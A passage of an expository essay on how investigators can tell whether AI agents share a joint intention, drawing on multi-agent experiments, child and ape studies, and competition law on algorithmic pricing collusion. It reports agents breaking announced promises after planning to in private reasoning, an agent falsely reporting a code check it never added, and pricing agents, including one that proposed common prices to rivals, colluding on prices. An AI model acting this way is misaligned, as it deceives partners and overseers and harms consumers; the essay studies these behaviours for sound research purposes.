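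The labels are also uncertain. In a check on 40 rounds, human annotation identified abandonment in 8 and the model in 9, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that only 6 rounds received the abandonment label from both, so human annotation did not support 3 of the model's 9 labels. An investigator who uses a model to code a long log should also have people code a sample of it.

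Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games with one pairing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in which both agents could see all the projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the agents held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent. Abandonment fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent, and the agents reached the best joint result about as often as before. In this game, the agents could know each other's goals almost perfectly and still not keep to what they had said.

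However, the prompt told each agent to maximize its own points, so an agent that broke its word may have done so deliberately, as a gamble. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet distinguished such choices from miscommunication.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, avoid this problem by giving all the agents the same reward. In one of their settings, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves. Each sees only its own resources and part of the shared ones, and they have up to six rounds of discussion. Wang and colleagues compared these groups with a single agent that had all the information, and with groups in which every member had it. The scores are percentages of the best possible reward, without help from calculation tools:

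| Model | One agent, full information | Group, divided information | Group, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

Groups with full information scored highest for all four models, apparently because discussion gave the agents a chance to catch mistakes. Dividing the information lowered the groups' scores even though no agent could gain at another's expense. When a plan between A and B fails, the investigator should therefore check whether they were mistaken about the resources before concluding that one of them broke the agreement.

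One agent in each group was the leader and could end the discussion alone, so a final allocation doesn't show that the others accepted it. Objections reveal more, as when one leader rejected a plan because it would overload a worker. The shared reward gave the leader a reason to care about this, but the objection still shows that the leader had checked the worker's part of the plan, which a plain "agreed" would not.

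### Reasoning traces as evidence

Agents in Yao and colleagues' game wrote private reasoning before each message, and one round shows both the value and the limits of such traces. An agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and bought its agreed share. The proposer bought 2 stone and 10 wood, which raised total demand for wood to 12 units when only 10 were available, so both got nothing.

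Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia", because the proposer works out a new purchase in its trace without referring to its own proposal. But it also assumes there that the partner took 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", so it had kept at least part of the conversation in view. It noted that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, if the supply allowed. It may have lost track of the partner's 2 wood or gambled that the wood would be available. Rerunning the decision with a reminder of the agreed amounts could help separate these explanations. If the proposer then bought 8 wood, it had probably lost track originally.

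The partner kept the agreement, but the reasons in its trace were mostly self-interested. It called the proposal fair, and reasoned that it could not run its own project a second time "unless I take all 10 stone, which they'd oppose". An agent that only adapts to the other for its own benefit could reason the same way.

The word "plan" in a trace may also refer to a private plan. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a negotiation in which the buyer, in its trace, plans to offer a larger down payment for a higher trade-in price. In its next trace, the seller plans to add accessories and bring the trade-in price back down. Each plan makes sense alone, but the two conflict over the trade-in price.

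Another reason "we" and "our plan" are weak evidence is that models learn from human text, in which even the sole author of a proof writes "we". The prompt can also supply such language, as it probably did in the shared-store experiment. The instructions in Yao and colleagues' game included a sample of private reasoning in which the agent decides to bluff, so an agent that later reasons about bluffing might be imitating the sample. A simple control is to give A the same task with no partner and count how often it still writes "we".

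Even a clear statement in a trace may not determine what the agent does. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single agent with full information considered giving three kitchen tasks to one worker. It calculated that the tasks would take 7 units of time when the worker had only 6, and wrote that this was not acceptable. Its final answer still gave the worker all three tasks. This contradiction is easy to spot because it is arithmetic. But if an agent writes that it will respect "our plan" and then acts for a different reason that happens to favour the same action, the log will show no contradiction.

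Lowe and colleagues' distinction also applies to a trace, which is in effect a message from an agent to itself and can predict the agent's action without influencing it. The investigator can stop the agent after it writes its trace, change "8 wood" to "6 wood", and let it continue. If the agent then buys 6, the trace affected the purchase. To test whether the agreement mattered, the investigator would have to keep the number and change the reason, for example from "we agreed on 8 wood" to "8 wood is best for me". If the agent acts the same in both versions, even when new information makes 10 wood more profitable, it was probably not relying on the agreement.

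### What "agreed" and silence are worth

The value of a recorded "agreed" depends on how readily the agent writes it. Suppose that reruns show an agent writing "agreed" in 95 per cent of the cases in which it goes on to follow a plan, and in 60 per cent of those in which it doesn't. If the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, then after an "agreed" the probability that the agent will follow the plan is

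0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent.

If the agent has the chance to agree and doesn't, the probability is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11 per cent.

If an agent agrees to almost everything, its agreement is therefore weak evidence, while its failure to agree is quite informative. Models differ in how often they agree. In Yao and colleagues' game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 per cent of explicit proposals and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Models may also reach a decision before checking it. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average in a photo-matching task that allowed sixteen, although the prompt encouraged agents to continue until they were sure.

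Unless A also acts on the plan, its reply of "agreed" shows mainly that it received the proposal and answered openly. This may be enough for a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, but it is weak evidence that A intends the joint result. Reports of finished work need the same caution. In one of Khatua and colleagues' failed runs, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't see the agent's files and had relied on the report. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32 per cent of the failures to agents that didn't do what they had promised.

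When agents do what they agreed to do, their conduct adds to the evidence only if it would have been unlikely without the agreement. In Yao and colleagues' game, pairs that exchanged no messages still reached the best joint result in 39.7 per cent of rounds when their goals were fully compatible. If A and B agree on a convenient arrangement and then follow it, they may have done the same without agreeing. It is stronger evidence if both keep to an arbitrary or inconvenient detail, such as a switch at 4.10 in the morning.

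Silence counts against agreement only if the agents had the opportunity and a reason to speak. If they had no channel, or part of the log is missing, the lack of messages is almost no evidence against agreement. A and B may also have little to discuss in an uneventful week because they are following an arrangement they accepted weeks ago. A direct question that gets no answer is stronger evidence against agreement. In another of Khatua and colleagues' failed runs, an agent asked which of several approaches its partner preferred and got no reply. The two had not agreed on the approach, whatever else they had settled, and both carried on with potentially incompatible assumptions.

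## Testing whether agents keep a commitment when it costs them

An observer often can't tell whether two people side by side are walking together until something happens. If one stops to tie a shoe and the other keeps going, as Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) point out in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, they were probably not together in any meaningful way. Agents A and B likewise reveal little while their agreement suits them both. The investigator needs a commitment test, a situation in which agents with a joint intention should act differently from agents that only know about each other. Five such situations fit the database move:

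| What happens | What a joint intention predicts | What mutual awareness predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another team offers A a faster machine if it closes the old database a day early | A declines, or asks B first | A accepts, unless B's trouble would also harm A's own task |
| A learns that the move is already complete, or that it is impossible | A tells B, even at some cost | A stops work, and tells B only if this helps A |
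| B falters because its tests keep failing | A finds out what is wrong and helps, or looks for another way to finish both jobs | A works around B, or helps only as far as it needs B's output |
| A finishes its own share early | A stays available until B has finished | A closes its task and moves on |
| A wants to leave | A asks B, or at least gives notice | A stops when stopping suits it |

A joint persistent goal creates a duty to inform, which here means telling B the news. Helping a faltering partner matters most in Bratman's account, and asking before leaving matters most in Gilbert's.

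An agent with a joint intention may still drop it if keeping it means giving up too much. For example, A could reasonably leave the move to deal with a break-in on another server. It therefore helps to run each test several times, varying how much A must give up to keep to the plan, and see when A drops it.

The investigator also has to check that A cares about what it gives up. If A ignores the offer of a faster machine even when working alone, turning it down while working with B is not evidence of a commitment to B.

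### When a partner stops playing

Developmental psychologists worked out several of these tests with children too young to explain what they intend. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult play four games with 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months. In one game, one player pushed up a cylinder so that the other could take a toy out from the far side. After two ordinary rounds, the adult stopped playing for 15 seconds in each of the next two.

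The children went through 249 interruptions in all. On average, the younger children mainly tried to bring the adult back into the game in 22 per cent of their interruptions and the older children in 38 per cent, but the difference was not significant. In the remaining interruptions, they mainly waited, tried to play alone or lost interest. Every child signalled to the adult at least once.

But a child who points at the cylinder may only want the toy. The adult would then be a "social tool", the term Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) use in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*. Their experiments varied whether the child needed the adult. The cylinder game takes two people, but in another game each player rolls a toy train down their own ramp and can do so alone. The experiments also varied why the adult stopped playing. In some rounds she was unable to go on, for instance because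 she had accidentally dropped her train, and in others she was unwilling and put it aside on purpose.

They counted the interruptions in which children encouraged her with gestures, such as handing back her toy. Each age group had 24 children:

| Situation | 27-month-olds | 21-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult unable to continue | 33% | 32% |
| Adult unwilling to continue | 19% | 17% |
| Child needed the adult | 25% | 25% |
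| Child did not need the adult | 27% | 26% |

A child who saw the adult only as a tool should have encouraged her more when the game required her. The experiments found no such difference, though with groups this small they could have missed a modest one. The children did respond differently depending on why she stopped. Six of the older children also protested at least once, and they did so only when she was unwilling to continue.

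These results don't show that an agreement mattered to the children. They may just have liked playing with an adult, and Warneken and colleagues note that children this young also tend to encourage a partner they have made no commitment with.

For the database agents, the investigator could make B stop either because its tests crash or because it has taken up another job, and separately vary whether A needs B's output. If A treats B as a tool, it should help only when it needs that output. If they have a joint intention, A should help when B is stuck, whether or not it needs the output, and should ask whether the plan still stands when B has taken up another job.

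### Children who have made an agreement

Gräfenhain and colleagues added a group without an agreement. They tested 36 three-year-olds with a large puppet operated by an adult. The puppet asked half of the children, "Will you play with me?" Each of these children agreed and worked with the puppet on one puzzle. The other children each did their own puzzle while the puppet did an identical one nearby. Both groups then encountered the same problems.

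| Event | What the child did | With an agreement | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puppet stopped on the way to fetch some blocks | Waited or helped | 67% | 20% |
| The puppet knocked over a puzzle | Helped before the experimenter noticed | 44% | 0% |
| The puppet refused to tidy up its blocks | Tidied up all the blocks | 78% | 50% |
| The puppet cheated | Told the experimenter | 28% | 28% |

The differences in the first two rows were significant and the one in the third was not. The share of children who helped with the fallen puzzle at any point (56 against 28 per cent) did not differ significantly either. The agreement therefore seems to have affected waiting and prompt help more than loyalty to a partner who cheated.

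However, the two groups differed in more than the agreement. The children who had agreed to play also shared a puzzle with the puppet, so when the puzzle fell over, their own work was on the floor. Gräfenhain and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the faster help. Investigators comparing agents with and without an agreement should therefore give both groups the same files, the same tasks and the same dependence on each other.

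*Children's developing commitments to joint goals* (Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello, 2012) reports an experiment in which 48 children worked on an apparatus in pairs, and one child in each pair got a reward before the other. The child rewarded first had nothing more to gain, but the partner could get a reward only if the work continued. Three-and-a-half-year-olds eagerly kept helping, but they helped less readily when the pair had not been collaborating. Two-and-a-half-year-olds did not show this commitment, although a second study confirmed that they understood the task.

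According to the 2025 review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Gräfenhain and others tempted three- and four-year-olds away from an activity with an adult and checked whether the children acknowledged that they were leaving, for instance by looking at the adult or handing over a tool. In an experiment with 144 children, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) had the partner leave instead (*Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*). A puppet that had agreed to play either asked the children's permission to stop, which they gave, or just told them that it was stopping. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) summarizes the broader finding that children protest when a partner breaks a joint commitment but accept it if the partner excuses itself first.

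Children may care less than expected about why a partner leaves. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, three-year-olds reacted no differently to a partner who left to have fun than to one who left to help someone in distress. The pairs had made no spoken agreement, so any commitment had to come from playing together repeatedly.

An agent may pass such tests without meeting the requirements of the philosophical accounts. *The Sense of Commitment* questions whether very young children can have commitments in the strict sense, which requires understanding common knowledge, but accepts that they respond to commitments "in some sense". Software might also pass only because it responds to a partner's reliance on it, which would not establish a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

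### Why the ape studies are still in dispute

Warneken and colleagues' 2006 study also tested three young chimpanzees. None tried to bring the adult back, and they showed no interest in the games that didn't produce food.

*Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with 18 adult or nearly adult apes and five infant bonobos. A person played tug-of-war with each ape using a garden hose, then suddenly let go. More than 60 per cent of the adults signalled to the person the first time this happened, but none of the infants did. The chimpanzees in the 2006 study were 33 to 51 months old, so they may have been too young to do this, though Heesen and colleagues tested no infant chimpanzees.

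Apes may also take leave of each other. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that bonobos and chimpanzees exchange looks and signals before they stop grooming or playing. In an experiment described in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, keepers interrupted bonobos that were grooming, and some of the bonobos signalled to their partners before stopping.

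Tomasello replies that an ape that returns to its partner may simply prefer company. He argues that a partner shows commitment by giving something up to keep the collaboration going. In one experiment, a reward reached one of two cooperating chimpanzees early, and that chimpanzee almost always took it and left. He also points out that the bonobo studies compare social activities with solitary ones, while the stricter studies of children compare two social activities, only one of which began with an agreement.

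Tomasello's objection is good, and it applies more strongly to language models because a model trained on human text may write a polite goodbye to anyone. If A announces that it is leaving, B should therefore ask it to stay for one more step, and the investigator should check whether A stays when doing so puts A at a disadvantage.

### What language models do after making a promise

Most of the evidence on language models concerns the first test, in which an agent gains by breaking its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six games for three to five players. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. Most did so without showing in their reasoning traces that they were aware of breaking a promise.

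But Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models had not committed themselves to anything. It would be like telling A that it had promised to keep the old database open and then seeing whether it does. They assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and they suggest that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too.

Their next experiment let the models make their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

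- Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. It did so 61.9 per cent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all lose.
- GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 per cent of its announcements in Weakest Link and 96.7 per cent in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal.
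- Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2 per cent in a fishing game to 98.6 per cent in El Farol, a game about a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of the players go.

Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is weak evidence of commitment, because in the standard version of this game a player gains nothing by making less effort than everyone else. Breaking an announcement also doesn't always hurt the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, close to the 3 that players get when everyone orders the cheap meal. GPT-5.2's agents broke theirs by announcing the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2 points each.

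Where the models broke their word most often, their private plans had described doing so beforehand in more than 90 per cent of cases, so they had not simply forgotten. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, where the figure was only 4.5 per cent. In groups that mixed models, some treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced gaps in their earnings that lasted from the first round to the last. If A and B use different models, they may therefore disagree about what an announcement commits them to.

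Even these announcements were not agreements, because nobody had to accept them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to testing agreements, because its customers and suppliers settle on a contract before acting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more as suppliers than the paper's own cooperative agent, but only by defecting often, in up to 42 per cent of games. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customer defections and 55.6 per cent of supplier defections as deliberate.

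Agents kept defecting even as the chance that they could meet the contracts' terms rose from 55 to 95 per cent, so the contracts' difficulty doesn't explain the defections. They also answered a partner's defection with their own in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games. This suggests that they treated the contract mainly as information about what their partner would do.

Some models cooperate so readily that keeping an agreement would be weak evidence of commitment. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models could contribute tokens to a common pool. Before they could communicate, the Claude agents cooperated every time, contributing an average of 10 tokens out of 20. If they had first agreed to give 10 each, the agreement would have seemed to produce this result.

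Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time in the same setting but deceived others in 0.9 per cent of cases. Qwen, which contributed nothing in that setting, later made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them. An investigator should therefore measure cooperation and promise-keeping separately.

It also helps to remove the selfish reasons for cooperating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated game, when they could no longer be rewarded or punished for it. Google's newest models cooperated throughout the repeated games but always defected when punishment was impossible. Putting the better offer in the last round, when B can't retaliate, would distinguish a commitment from fear of B's response. The test would still need a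 control group without an agreement, to check that the agent doesn't cooperate with everyone.

Breaking a promise also differs from making one that was impossible to keep from the start. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make promises they lack the means to keep. For example, A might tell B that it will report back in the morning, although A's session ends at midnight and nothing will restart it. A's silence the next day would not show whether it was loyal. Before each test, the investigator should confirm that A has a working channel, enough steps and a record of its promise.

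Shi and colleagues' two experiments did not include the other four tests. Their agents never had news about a joint goal to pass on or a partner in difficulty, and they could not finish their share early or leave the game. The experiments designed for children are fairly easy to adapt to software.

### A worked test: will A warn B?

Suppose, as before, that A discovers that the new machine can't hold the customer tables and that no other machine is available. B can't see the error. A has five steps left in its session and a small job of its own, such as compressing old log files, that needs all five. Warning B takes one step, so A can either warn B or finish its own job.

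A and B have agreed to move the billing system together. Suppose A would warn B in 80 per cent of trials if they had a joint intention, and in 20 per cent if they had only mutual awareness. The first rate is below 100 per cent because even a committed agent may not grasp what an error message implies. These rates and all the results that follow are illustrative.

In 20 independent trials, A warns B 16 times and stays silent 4 times. To weigh the two explanations, the investigator divides the probability of this result under one by its probability under the other:

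(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / (0.2¹⁶ × 0.8⁴) = 4¹⁶ / 4⁴ = 4¹² = 16,777,216.

The evidence for joint intention over mutual awareness gets four times stronger with each warning and four times weaker with each silence. Overall, it favours joint intention by about 17 million to one.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed rates. If an agent with mutual awareness would warn B half the time, perhaps because it expects to need B's help later, the same 16 warnings favour joint intention by only

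(0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 47 to one.

The investigator should therefore measure the rate for agents without an agreement instead of guessing it.

A more serious problem is that A may report every failure to everyone. If this habit also produces a warning in 80 per cent of trials, the 16 warnings are equally likely under the habit and under a joint intention. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and more trials of the same kind would not separate the two explanations.

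*Adding a control group.* In a second set of 20 trials, A and B know the same things but have no agreement. They have read each other's files, each knows that the other has, and A knows that B's service depends on the new database. They also exchange as many messages as the other pair, but only to state their goals and current plans. The three explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Warnings with an agreement | Warnings without one |
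|---|---|---|
| Joint intention, formed through the agreement | 80% | 20% |
| Mutual awareness only | 20% | 20% |
| Habit of reporting everything | 80% | 80% |

Suppose A warns B in 4 of the 20 control trials. The probability of this result is proportional to 0.8⁴ × 0.2¹⁶ under the habit and to 0.2⁴ × 0.8¹⁶ under joint intention. The result therefore favours joint intention by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million to one. The trials with an agreement had already counted against mutual awareness by the same factor. If A had instead warned B in 16 of the control trials, the result would have favoured the habit by that factor.

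With 10 warnings in the control group, the likelihood ratio between joint intention and the habit would be 1, but neither explanation would fit the data. An agent that warns 20 per cent of the time would send 10 or more warnings in only about 0.3 per cent of such experiments, and one that warns 80 per cent of the time would send 10 or fewer just as rarely. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares only the explanations that the investigator has put into it. A may instead have a moderate habit of reporting, which the agreement strengthens.

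A clear difference between the groups could also arise because the word "agreed" in A's context works like an instruction, making A more helpful whenever it appears. A third group can test this. In this group, A and B make the same agreement but release each other from it before A finds the error. The old agreement is still in A's context, but a joint intention would have ended, so warnings should fall to about the level of the control group. If they stay near 80 per cent, the wording probably produced them.

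### Errors that a large ratio can hide

If A's prompt tells it to keep its teammates informed, then A warning B about a failure shows only that A follows its prompt. The same problem arises if A and B agreed to tell each other about failures, because A may be carrying out that one term without being committed to the joint result. For this test, the agreement should therefore name only the goal and leave A to work out that B needs to know.

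An error that appears just when A has one step too few may look contrived, and if A suspects a test, it may do what it thinks the examiner wants. A control group helps if both groups are equally suspicious, but a solemn agreement followed by a temptation may look more like a test than the temptation alone. The investigator can make the groups more alike by having the control pair agree on something unrelated, such as how to name their files. The investigator can also search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested, although a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that A had no suspicion. Some trials should also be set in long stretches of ordinary work.

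Shi and colleagues report about 126,000 observations of whether agents kept their word, drawn from 2,520 trials with five agents and ten rounds each. Observations within a trial are not independent, because the agents influence one another by seeing each other's announcements and remembering earlier rounds. The number of trials is therefore the better guide to how much evidence the experiment contains.

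The same problem could affect A's 20 trials. Suppose they consist of five scenarios with four runs each, and A warns B in every run of four scenarios and in none of the fifth. The repeated runs show how reliably A behaves in a given scenario, but the investigator has only five results from which to draw a conclusion about scenarios in general. Four warnings and one silence favour joint intention by 4³, or 64 to one, compared with 17 million to one in the original calculation.

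Gräfenhain and colleagues chose one of their measures after seeing the data. While coding their videos, they decided to look at where the children had put the blocks. Of the children with an agreement, 72 per cent had used both their own container and the puppet's, against 35 per cent of the others. This difference was significant, but the planned comparison of how many children tidied up all the blocks found no significant difference. They say how they came to the measure and that they don't know why the children used both containers, so the result is best taken as an idea for a new experiment.

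An investigator who runs five commitment tests has several chances to find a joint intention that isn't there. Suppose agents A and B have no joint intention, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of suggesting one anyway. The chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, so reporting only that test would be misleading. The investigator could also make the evidence for joint intention look stronger by setting the predicted rate of warnings at 80 per cent after counting 16 in 20 trials, or by deciding after the trials that a line in A's own log counts as a warning to B.

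To avoid this, the investigator should write down before the first run the predicted rates, the number of trials and the definition of a warning, and should report all five tests. If the investigator finds a possible new explanation in the logs, they can test it with fresh trials.

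## How competition law separates agreement from parallel conduct

Courts have had to tell acting together from knowing about each other for over a century. Suppose a petrol station raises its price by 5 cents and the station across the road follows within the hour. This is legal if the second owner saw the first's sign and decided independently to match it, but it is illegal price fixing if the two agreed on the rise beforehand. The prices are the same either way, so a court has to look for other evidence of an agreement.

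### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts take this to require some form of agreement. The usual definition comes from *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), in which a wholesaler claimed that Monsanto had stopped supplying it as part of a price-fixing scheme with other distributors. Those distributors had complained about the wholesaler. The Supreme Court held that complaints alone don't establish an agreement, even if Monsanto acted because of them. The evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the parties acted independently, and must suggest "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" with an unlawful aim. The wholesaler's evidence met this standard.

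The Court also considered distributors that follow a manufacturer's suggested prices. According to *Proof of a Vertical Conspiracy under Monsanto*, this becomes an agreement only if the manufacturer sought the distributor's acceptance and the distributor communicated it. In the log of agents A and B, the equivalent would be a proposal and an acceptance.

Parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore sued film distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors for this reason. *Twombly* (2007) applied the same principle to the opening stage of a lawsuit. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, and the Court held that it was not enough to allege that the companies had stayed out.

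Courts therefore look for additional facts, known as plus factors. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, lists a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy, such as secret meetings. The list is not exhaustive. Conduct against self-interest resembles a commitment test. A station that raises its price alone will lose customers, so the rise may make sense only if the owner expects the station across the road to follow.

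But that expectation need not come from an agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms each earn 0.20 per period at the monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34 and leaves each rival 0.08. If the others respond by competing, all four earn about 0.08. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a patient firm may therefore hold its price without having agreed to anything. So when there are only a few sellers and each can see what the others charge, holding a high price is weak evidence of agreement.

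### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. In its *Dyestuffs* judgment (1972), the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an actual agreement. Firms may still adapt on their own to what they see their rivals doing.

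The *Eturas* case shows how little communication a concerted practice may require. Eturas ran an online booking platform for travel agencies in Lithuania. It told the agencies through the platform's internal messaging system that it was introducing a common cap on discounts, then applied the cap through its software. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Eturas*, the Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies. A Lithuanian court then asked the EU Court of Justice (2016) whether it could presume that the agencies had known about the message and taken part.

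The Court of Justice replied that sending the message was not enough, because the agencies were entitled to the presumption of innocence. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Inadvertent collusion in e-commerce* (2016) explains that the national court had to establish that the agencies knew what the message contained. An agency could answer that it never received the message or opened it much later. If an agency knew, the authorities could presume that it had participated unless it distanced itself. According to Informa Connect, it could do so by objecting to the platform operator, informing the competition authorities, or systematically acting against the cap. It didn't have to write to the other recipients, because it couldn't know who they were.

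The requirement of knowledge applies readily to software agents, since an investigator must show that a notice reached an agent before drawing conclusions from its response. But silence can't be treated as evidence of agreement in the same way, because the legal presumption only settles who has to prove what, and an agent may be silent because it saw no need to reply. The software also applied the cap automatically, so an agency could comply without deciding anything. With AI agents, an investigator could keep the message and remove the automatic cap. If the agents then limited their discounts only in runs with the message, they would be acting on it, though each might only be doing what it had been told.

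### Pricing agents with no instruction to collude

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) examined whether language models would arrive at high prices by themselves. Two agents built on GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Before each choice, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The prompt told each agent to maximize long-run profit but did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

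Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above 1.47, the competitive level at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. They were higher with the profit prompt, and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92.

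The agents' written plans offer a partial explanation. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered the price by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both results, because the prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92 over cost, but they show that the plans influenced the prices.

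*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that models' written reasoning is too unreliable to serve as evidence of collusion. This warning is sensible for reading a single log, but it applies less to tests that replace the written reasoning and rerun the agent.

However, even a plan that influences prices may concern only the agent's own profit. One of the implanted sentences advises against constant undercutting "to protect profit margins", which a firm could want to do without any regard for its competitor. The agents' behaviour is also consistent with best replies in a repeated game. They tended to lower their prices slightly after the competitor did, as if to punish it. In runs with the prompt about profit, a cut of 0.10 by the competitor predicted a price only about 0.01 lower in the next period. These results can be explained without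 a joint intention, and under the American test there was no agreement between the agents' firms either.

### Later experiments

Newer models still set high prices. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt about profit, the average price was 1.79. They had also told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future retaliation matter less. Prices stayed at about 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

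To test whether the agents need to share a model, Lee ran markets of four firms for 200 periods, again without communication. The agents used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. In markets where every agent used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini agents captured 72 per cent, and DeepSeek agents captured 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

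Taken together, mixed-model markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, so running the same model can't fully explain the collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep its price high while the others charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut by cutting its own price only about one time in five, and it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A court looking for conduct against self-interest might see this as a sacrifice for the group, although the agents had no way of agreeing to one.

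Prices also depend on the number and type of competing agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents raised prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level, three raised them 36 per cent, and five raised them only 3 per cent. Language-model agents that faced an older type of learning program stayed near competitive prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise finds that the way firms deploy their agents affects prices, so an auditor who examines only the prompts and models may miss the cause.

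Agents that can message each other may go beyond parallel conduct. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test, reported by the company Andon Labs in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". If the rivals accepted the proposal, this was much closer to an agreement than anything in the experiments without messages. US agencies have argued that an invitation to act together can produce an unlawful agreement when firms accept it through their conduct, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). An investigator would still have to check whether the rivals raised their prices because of the proposal or would have done so anyway.

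### The law in late 2026

The leading American cases concern rivals that use the same pricing software. Lawyers compare such an arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. The rim is an agreement among the customers, without which there are only separate contracts with the software company.

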